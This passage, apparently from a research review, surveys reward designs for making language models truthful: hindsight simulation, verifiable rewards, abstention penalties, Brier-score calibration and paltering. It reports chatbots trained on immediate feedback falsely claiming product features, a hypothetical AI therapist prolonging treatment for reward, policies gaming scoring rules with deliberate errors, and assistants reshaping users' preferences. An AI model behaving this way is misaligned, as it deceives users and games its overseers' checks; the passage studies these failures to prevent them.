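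Something like this happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. In real therapy, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success might repeat the first exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward.

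A known remedy is to reward changes in value instead of value itself. Approaching the goal then earns points, retreating loses them, and standing still earns nothing. Van Roy describes another remedy, a learning method that assumes people's choices reflect both the rewards in a clip and the value of its last position, and estimates the two separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and their example shows why even a small error in the separation can matter.

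Their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they acknowledge that their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. The error also matters less when each episode is a single answer, because the policy cannot prolong the episode, and the right score for the answer is the benefit expected to follow from it. The danger applies to assistants trained over long conversations or repeated visits. A criterion of truth would not remove it, because everything the AI therapist told its patients could be true.

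### Hindsight simulation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study forecasts that are wrong because of what the assistant said. The title stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The researchers divide time into a conversation and a later period in which the user acts, and define the user's utility as the discounted sum of rewards in the later period. They then compare two estimates of that utility:

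- The foresight value is the utility that the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the utility that follows from what the user does after the conversation, averaged over an independent estimate of the facts.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the models on sale has it. A chatbot falsely claims that one does, leaving the shopper 90% sure of it. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. With an honest chatbot, the shopper would have bought nothing, which has a value of 0 on both measures. The false claim therefore scores 0.8 points higher than the honest answer under immediate feedback, but 1 point lower under hindsight feedback.

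Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences, because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. After talking to the chatbot, a real or simulated user makes a decision. A language model acting as a world model then generates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper wanted. The rater sees this result before judging the chatbot.

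Liang and colleagues propose leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, because what the chatbot tells the user can affect the outcome only through what the user does. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution can persuade someone to buy it, but it doesn't change the television's resolution. If the prompt included the claim, the world model might treat it as true and generate a satisfied customer, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for deception.

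They argue that the method tolerates an inaccurate world model, because errors that do not depend on the chatbot's words do not reward it for distorting what it says. Their test supports this for the tasks they used. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model lowered the average utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 for a chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

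However, the chatbot's words still influence which decision the user makes, and so which result the world model generates. Under strong optimisation pressure, a policy could learn to steer users towards decisions whose results the world model overrates. If the world model contained the misconception that antibiotics cure colds, it would generate quick recoveries for users who took them, and feedback given in hindsight would reward the same bad advice as the thumbs-up did.

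### The experiments in a simulated shop

The main experiments take place in an online shop. Each shopper has one essential requirement and three products to choose from, and the chatbot can see a table of features that the shopper cannot. Each feature is present, absent or unspecified. The utility rule is simple:

| Shopper's decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product that lacks the required feature | −1 |
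| Buys a product that has the required feature | Lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid |

A shopper who pays $950 for a suitable dishwasher when another suitable one costs $770 therefore gets 770/950, or 0.81.

To collect training data, Liang and colleagues had a large language model play the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its decisions and then stated which shop's service was more satisfactory, either immediately or after learning about the product it had bought. They collected 10,000 such comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models, Llama‑2‑7B and Llama‑3‑8B.

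Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that satisfied customers but served them badly. After this training, Llama‑2‑7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, as mentioned above. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. In the paper's examples, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback often claimed that a product had a feature when this was not specified. It told one customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's table did not give the resolution.

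More optimisation seems to have made this worse. With immediate feedback, training directly on the stored comparisons gave a utility of −0.51. Reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps generating new answers and adjusting to their scores, gave −0.71.

The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States to shop once each with a version of Llama‑3‑8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and the price, and then bought something or left. They all rated the chatbot, and then the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and the buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

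| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are nearly identical, so a developer could not have used them to tell which one was helping its customers. Users of the chatbot trained by ordinary RLHF ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The researchers found no significant correlation between these users' immediate ratings and how well they had done (p = 0.47), but a clear one for users of the hindsight chatbot. Honest advice also barely reduced immediate satisfaction, which is encouraging for a company worried about losing customers to a more flattering rival.

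Liang and colleagues also ran the trained models on general tests, although they had been trained only on shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, average accuracy on questions about hallucination (the invention of facts) was 0.44 for the original Llama‑3‑8B, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. Sycophancy, measured by how much answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, rose from 0.685 to 0.700 with ordinary RLHF and fell to 0.667 with hindsight training. The effect on sycophancy is small, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results. The hindsight model also refused more requests for private information (71%, against 62% for the original), so part of what transferred may have been general caution.

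The results of this study may not generalise far. The models are small and old by current standards. The participants chose from a menu of questions and read replies generated in advance. Every task had a known right answer and an outcome that arrived within minutes. In a check against people, the simulated customer's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten scenarios, but ten matches out of ten would happen about one time in three even if the true rate of agreement were 90%.

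### How the facts entered

The comparisons used in training were based only on which shop had given more satisfactory service. Nobody marked the chatbot's statements true or false, yet it became more truthful. This is the best evidence so far against needing a separate criterion of truth. People's satisfaction may be enough as a reward signal if they can see how things turned out.

The facts still affected the later rating through the simulated result, as the tracking test borrowed from Nozick shows. If the television really had 8K resolution, with the same conversation and purchase, the customer's immediate rating would not change, but the later rating would rise because the simulated result would be different. Hindsight feedback is therefore a truth-tracking criterion for claims about the required feature of the product the customer bought, even though nobody labelled it as one.

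Feedback given after the outcome stops tracking truth when the outcome doesn't reveal that a claim was false. Liang and colleagues give an example from their own method. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see any prices. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot, trained with hindsight, said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, later learned that its racks were adjustable, and so had no reason to complain. The later rating would have been the same if the cheaper model had lacked adjustable racks and the chatbot's claim had been true.

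The researchers also trained models with "oracle hindsight", in which the rater sees all the facts, not just those about the purchase. This should expose the false claim about the dishwashers, but it effectively gives the rater the correct answers.

A related problem is that "regret" has two meanings. In the shopping trial, it meant wanting to return a purchase. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, defines it as what a user lost by following a recommendation. The buyer of the $950 dishwasher has no regret in the first sense and $180 of it in the second. Only the second sense accounts for the withheld option, and calculating it requires knowing what the user could have had instead.

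Falsehoods that discourage action are even harder to catch. In the trial, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot could talk them out of a good product without their ever finding out. An adviser who wrongly tells someone that a job is beyond their reach may likewise never hear a complaint. Whether advice gets tested also depends on how well the adviser argues for it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites earlier experiments in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Some sound advice will therefore not be followed and will produce no outcome to learn from.

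### Later feedback in real use

Most evidence from products still comes from the conversation itself. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, treats users' positive and negative reactions as natural supervision for both training and evaluation. One of its tasks is to restore a user's satisfaction after a complaint. A complaint can provide information about a failure, but only one that the user has noticed by then.

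Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to collect later judgments during everyday use. They built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after it happens. When an email that seems related arrives, such as a hotel confirmation after a conversation about travel, the extension shows the conversation again and prompts for new ratings. Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

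Most revisions lowered the rating. Trust ratings fell 32 times and rose 8 times, and accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose 3 times. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. More than two-thirds of the recorded events concerned homework. The result is weak evidence that later ratings are harsher, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

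Their interviews give more detail on why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. A colleague then pointed out that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this elsewhere. The two-day delay gave someone who knew the facts time to speak up, but it would have changed nothing if everyone in the office had shared the mistake.

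Some companies already train on later signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that adds rewards for deeper engagement within a session and for taking up new interests, and also accounts for negative patterns of engagement. The system improved engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest has deployed it in several parts of its service. These rewards reflect later behaviour than a click does, but they still measure use of the product. If an assistant were trained on such rewards, a user who kept coming back for false reassurance would count as a success. This is a realistic worry, since the participants whom Cheng and colleagues assigned to an approving chatbot were more willing to return to it.

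The first practical problem with measuring welfare instead is that people drop out. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys on a platform for studying news recommendations, even though the surveys were short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. The people who drop out may differ from those who stay, so the study had to correct its estimates for this. A reward based on such replies would give the most weight to the people still willing to answer.

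The more later consequences count, the longer developers must wait for a reward that reflects them. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback after N steps leaves an error of at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount factor. A fraction γ^(N+1) of the total weight falls after the rater stops looking. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, a rater who looks back after two weeks has covered 79% of the total weight. With a factor of 0.99, which still gives a day one month away about three-quarters of today's weight, the same rater has covered 14%.

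Even when an outcome is known in time to be used as feedback, its cause still has to be identified. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people reconsider their beliefs about a separation. A month later, users' scores on a distress scale had fallen by 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 in a control group. The chatbot's advantage had shrunk since the first week but was still detectable. A reward based on recovery alone would credit the chatbot with the whole improvement, although about three-quarters of it also occurred in the control group. Antibiotics get credit in the same way when a cold clears up on its own.

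Comparing heavy and light users doesn't solve this either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week study of chatbot use in which the conditions researchers assigned made no significant difference to outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. The extra use may have harmed them, or people who were already doing badly may have used the chatbot more.

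A controlled trial avoids that ambiguity but may show little benefit to reward. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Among those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT‑4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but the paper concludes that this did not improve their well-being. The follow-up came two weeks after the conversation, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. An average effect near zero could hide benefits to some people and harm to others. But a reward based on such a measure would mostly reflect unrelated events in people's lives, so a policy would need an enormous number of conversations to learn anything from it.

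### When the advice changes what the user wants

Liang and colleagues define utility using a term for the user's preferences, which they hold fixed throughout. Advice about which television to buy probably doesn't change people's preferences, but advice about how to live may change them.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to groups that determined which topics they talked about. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a person to talk to about personal issues. According to the paper, AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

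Any reward based on a later judgment can be affected by changes in the user's preferences. Suppose a user wants to repair a friendship after a quarrel, and the assistant encourages them to let it go. A month later the friendship is over, and the user has come to think that it was never worth much. They now see the outcome as a gain and rate the advice highly, although it was a loss by the preferences they had at the start. An assistant trained on the later rating can therefore succeed either by helping people get what they want or by changing their preferences to fit the outcome.

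Judging the assistant by the user's original preferences would be too strict, since people often ask for advice because they are unsure what they want, and a good teacher improves a pupil's tastes. Checking for truth helps in some of these cases. If the assistant persuaded the user by misdescribing what the friend had done, checking its account against the facts would count against the advice, however pleased the user is now. But if it only kept telling the user that they deserved better, there may be no false statement to find.

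### Outcome rewards and very capable systems

Rewarding outcomes also carries a risk that grows with the system's ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that evaluate the results of a system's actions from objectives that evaluate the actions themselves. The first kind lets a developer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the system free to reach a high score in ways the developer never considered.

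Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed and imperfect outcome-based objective will provably produce far worse results than a system acting at random. This is because a competent system can change much of the world in pursuit of the wrong target, while random actions are too ineffective to do much damage. Specifying the objective precisely enough to prevent this would take an impractical amount of information. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and can still produce valuable results.

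The proof assumes a system that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest score, and a 7-billion-parameter shopping assistant is far from that. It also assumes that the objective never changes, whereas developers revise theirs when they notice something wrong. The proof still has some force as a warning about where optimisation can lead. A chatbot rewarded for reported recovery from colds could do well by giving better advice, by seeking out users who were about to recover anyway, or by persuading people to report that they feel fine. Checking its statement about antibiotics against a medical reference rewards only the better advice.

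## Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

The most direct way to make a reward depend on truth is to check answers against something that settles the question, such as a known fact, a calculation or a retrieved document, and reward those that match. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is usually 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 for one that doesn't. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes training with this reward as the standard method for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

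A program can check a short factual answer by looking for the exact words in the key. For mathematics, it can check whether two expressions are equal, so that 0.5 and 1/2 both count, and for code it can run a set of tests. When a correct answer could be worded in many ways, a second language model can check whether it matches the key in meaning.

These rewards pass the test borrowed from Nozick as long as the key is right.

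### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A reward that depends on whether answers are correct can still encourage a policy to make them up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday that never appeared in its training text. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

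If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever some answer has any chance of being right.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, illustrates this by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

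Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

The falsehoods begin before any reward training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a base model can't infer the ones that rarely appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward abstaining.

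Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence training indirectly because developers choose methods and models that do well on them. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. With verifiable rewards the incentive is direct, because the model is trained to increase the right-or-wrong score itself.

### A price for being wrong

The obvious remedy is to charge for errors. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by one of the paper's authors, proposes +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error costs c points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

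p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

The average reward for answering is above zero, the reward for abstaining, only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 1/2 when c = 1 and 3/4 when c = 3. The table shows the average reward for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
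| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An assistant that is 60% sure whether two medicines are safe together should therefore answer if c is 1 and abstain if c is 3.

A small penalty for wrong answers would change the SimpleQA ranking. Any c above about 0.04 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With c = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51. Both would have scored higher, at zero, by abstaining on every question, but neither had been told about a penalty.

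Kalai and colleagues make that warning a main part of their proposal. Each question would include a threshold t and an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one penalty will answer too often or too rarely under another. If the penalty is stated, a single model can be the best at every threshold, and an auditor can check whether it abstains more as the threshold rises.

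The formula doesn't determine c. Kalai and colleagues note that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake does, but that this varies with the question, the application and the user. A wrong drug dose, for example, should be penalised more than a wrong birthday.

### Three-way rewards in practice

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with c = 1. They compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

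In their training method, the policy writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer becomes more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, the two-way reward gives both −1, so neither becomes more likely. The three-way reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so the policy moves towards abstaining.

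The threshold of 1/2 follows from these averages, without anyone estimating a probability. An abstention scores above the group average when wrong answers outnumber right ones, because the average is then below zero, and scores below it when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a correct answer discourages abstention, but their formula doesn't quite imply this. A group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention has an average of −0.625, so training makes the abstention more likely, though it reinforces the correct answer more strongly.

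The main tests used CRAG, a set of factual questions given to the model along with retrieved documents. The results below are for Llama‑3.1‑8B, a small model from Meta.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 52.7% | 7.6% | 39.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

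The two-way reward produced the most correct answers but left the policy wrong about as often as RLHF did. A criterion of truth that counts only successes therefore gave people who act on the answers little protection against falsehoods. Changing to the three-way reward reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong ones by 20.1. The trade-off was less favourable on average across four sets of questions, where correct answers fell by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 28.9.

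Most of the new abstentions seem to have been on questions the model could not answer correctly. On a subset of CRAG questions so hard that almost no method could answer them, the policy trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while the policy trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly all of them. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, wrong answers also fell, from 16.3% to 12.7%, and correct answers rose slightly.

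Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the confidence threshold for answering to 25% and 75%. With the lower reward, the policy abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. With the higher one, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance. However, they measure truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which gives each outcome the same weight as the neutral reward does. If the measure gave half a point for abstaining, the policy trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward controls how cautious a policy becomes, but it can't establish the right level of caution.

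A poor checker can undo all this. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based program instead of a language model to compare answers with the key, the policy abstained on the vast majority of questions, answered 3.6% wrongly and got almost none right. The threshold of 1/2 may explain why. If a policy is right 80% of the time, but the program accepts only half of its correct answers because the rest are worded differently from the key, the policy receives +1 only 40% of the time. That is below the threshold, so abstaining gives a higher expected reward.

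### Why honest confidence maximises the Brier score

When a model answers "I don't know", it doesn't tell the user whether its best answer is 45% or 5% likely to be right. Stating that probability could be more useful to the user, but the reward has to encourage the model to state it honestly.

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that does this. Let q be the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's penalty is (q − outcome)². If a forecaster believes that the probability is p, the penalty they expect from stating q is

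p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term in the last line doesn't depend on what the forecaster states. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by stating what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

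Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by stating 70% and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. That rule rewards exaggeration, even though it also appears to penalise inaccuracy.

If the Brier score is the whole reward, a policy could avoid any penalty by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. This is because the unavoidable part of the penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct, and it is zero when p is either 0 or 1.

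### Correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues close this gap by adding the right-or-wrong reward back in. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². For an answer with probability p of being right, the Brier derivation gives the average reward in one step:

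p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

When the policy states its confidence honestly, the last term is zero and the average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the policy still earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one answer to a question about two medicines has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, they earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average with honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

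Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. The logarithmic score also makes honesty optimal, and it penalises a correct answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q). But these penalties have no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a policy can therefore avoid them by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. Even with honest confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberate error, which would earn about 0, would be better. This remains true up to a probability of about 65%.

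Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from a set of five options, predicted the next draw and stated its confidence. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The version trained with the logarithmic score did this almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated despite an accuracy of zero. The version trained with the Brier score was also well calibrated, and it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. A developer who compared only their calibration would have chosen the first version.

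The relative weight of the two terms matters for the same reason. If a developer counted the Brier penalty twice to stress honesty, the average reward with honest confidence would be 2p² − p. This is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so a deliberate error would again earn more reward than such an answer.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5‑7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to vary how much of the needed information the model was given. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

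| Method | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Correct on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row shows what a model would score if it claimed certainty about everything, since it was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was the remaining 37 points. On the other tests, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse than the base model's. Adding the Brier term corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA. The term had a similar effect when the model was trained on mathematics, reducing the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Instructing the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reflect on its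 uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward, and reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The drop in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. A separate model trained to predict whether each answer is right does nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from having an answer key rather than from this reward, though a second model takes more compute. Good calibration also doesn't mean that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error and an average Brier penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model.

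When a model states its confidence, users can apply their own thresholds, whereas the three-way reward fixes one threshold for everyone during training. Someone settling a bet may act on an answer at 55%, while someone about to take a medicine may want 99%. Wei and colleagues object that a model trained to state its confidence always answers, and the formula supports this, since p² is never below zero. But users who can see the confidence can disregard answers that fall below their threshold.

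### Where the answer key runs out

Damani and colleagues found that mistakes by the automatic checker could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Every verifiable reward limits training to questions whose answers can be checked, which excludes personal questions such as whether to forgive a friend.

Many factual questions are also hard to score. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines, which a checker can't tell from the question and answer alone. If a biography contains thirty claims and two are false, marking the whole answer "wrong" gives it the same score as one that is entirely invented. Kalai and colleagues' scheme also gives every error the same penalty, whether it is a misspelt name or a dangerous dose.

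An answer key can be wrong, and training then rewards the policy for agreeing with the key's errors. If a medical key contained the misconception about antibiotics, training would make the policy assert it. The Brier term would also raise the policy's stated confidence, q, because it rewards q for matching the chance that the answer agrees with the key. The policy could be perfectly calibrated against that key. A developer can reduce this risk by checking the key, which is easier than checking every answer, but changing the scoring rule will not reveal the error.

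Calibration on scored questions is also weak evidence of calibration on unscored ones. In the experiment above, calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other tests, even though those tests also had answer keys. An average can hide differences between subjects even when the questions are familiar. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question and is right 95% of the time about history and 65% of the time about medicine. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but patients who rely on its stated confidence would trust its medical answers too much.

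### Misleading truths

An answer can pass every check described so far and still deceive. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study this in *Machine Bullshit*, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. One variety they list is paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. In their example, an assistant says that a fund has historically shown strong returns but omits its high risks.

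The researchers, who also ran the hindsight experiments in the simulated shop, first tested for outright falsehoods. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third it left the matter open. Everything else stayed the same, so the design is very close to the test borrowed from Nozick, applied to a chatbot's claims instead of its reward. The table shows how often Llama‑3‑8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

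| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the claim was 76 percentage points more common when it was true than when it was false; after training, the difference was 30 points. A standard measure of association between facts and claims, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

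Liang and colleagues argue that the model had not lost track of the facts. They estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question about the feature, and found that the main change was in how closely its claims followed those beliefs. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim. A model that always reports its beliefs scores 0, as does one that consistently lies, because lying also requires attention to the truth. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1.

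A verifiable reward could deal with the false claims in this experiment, since they can be checked against the product table. It wouldn't address paltering, which Liang and colleagues report became more frequent and more harmful after the same training. An assistant could tell the user with the cold, "Many people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within a week." This is true because most colds clear up within about a week anyway, so the assistant could honestly report close to 100% confidence. The answer would receive nearly the highest possible reward for correctness and calibration while leaving the user with the same false belief as the original flattery.

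An answer key identifies which statements are true, but not which of them a model should make. If several true replies earn full marks, any other influence on the reward decides between them. If developers also score how much people like the answer, that influence is immediate satisfaction, and training would select the true replies that people like most.

Penalising paltering directly requires someone to recognise it. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people hardly agreed on which answers contained the forms of bullshit that Liang and colleagues describe, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model acting as judge matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. The model may therefore catch blatant cases, but when people are more divided, matching the majority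 is weak evidence that its verdict is correct.

A more promising approach is to use the answer key to check what readers believe after reading a reply. For the reply about antibiotics, a developer could ask readers whether the pills shorten a cold and score the reply on their answers. A reply that is true but misleading would then fail. This works only for beliefs that the developer thinks to ask about and that an answer key covers.

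### Rewarding justified confidence

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a conceptual paper without new data, argues that RLHF rewards the impression of reliability, which is a deeper fault than missing penalties. On this account, raters prefer fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound informed whether or not they have grounds. DeVilling proposes rewarding confidence that the evidence justifies.

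The diagnosis fits the rise in unfounded claims in the shopping scenarios, but DeVilling goes too far in saying that truth has no influence on RLHF training. Raters often prefer the truth when they can recognise it, and in the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested, corrections outscored agreement on most prompts.

DeVilling's best argument is that calibration is not enough. If a model is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, its internal probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", the user can't tell which answers to doubt. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* partly answers this objection by making the model state its confidence. However, the number is separate from the answer, which can still read as a flat assertion, and a product could leave the number out.

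A right-or-wrong reward gives credit for lucky guesses, like that of the travellers who found water by following a mirage. With the Brier term, bluffing earns less on average than reporting honest confidence, but an unfounded claim of certainty still gets full marks when it happens to be correct. A reward for justified confidence would withhold those marks. It could in principle also be used where no answer key exists, since a checker can assess whether the sources support a claim without knowing the right answer in advance.

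To make the idea precise, DeVilling proposes a confidence–evidence ratio:

Φ = average confidence of expression ÷ average support from evidence

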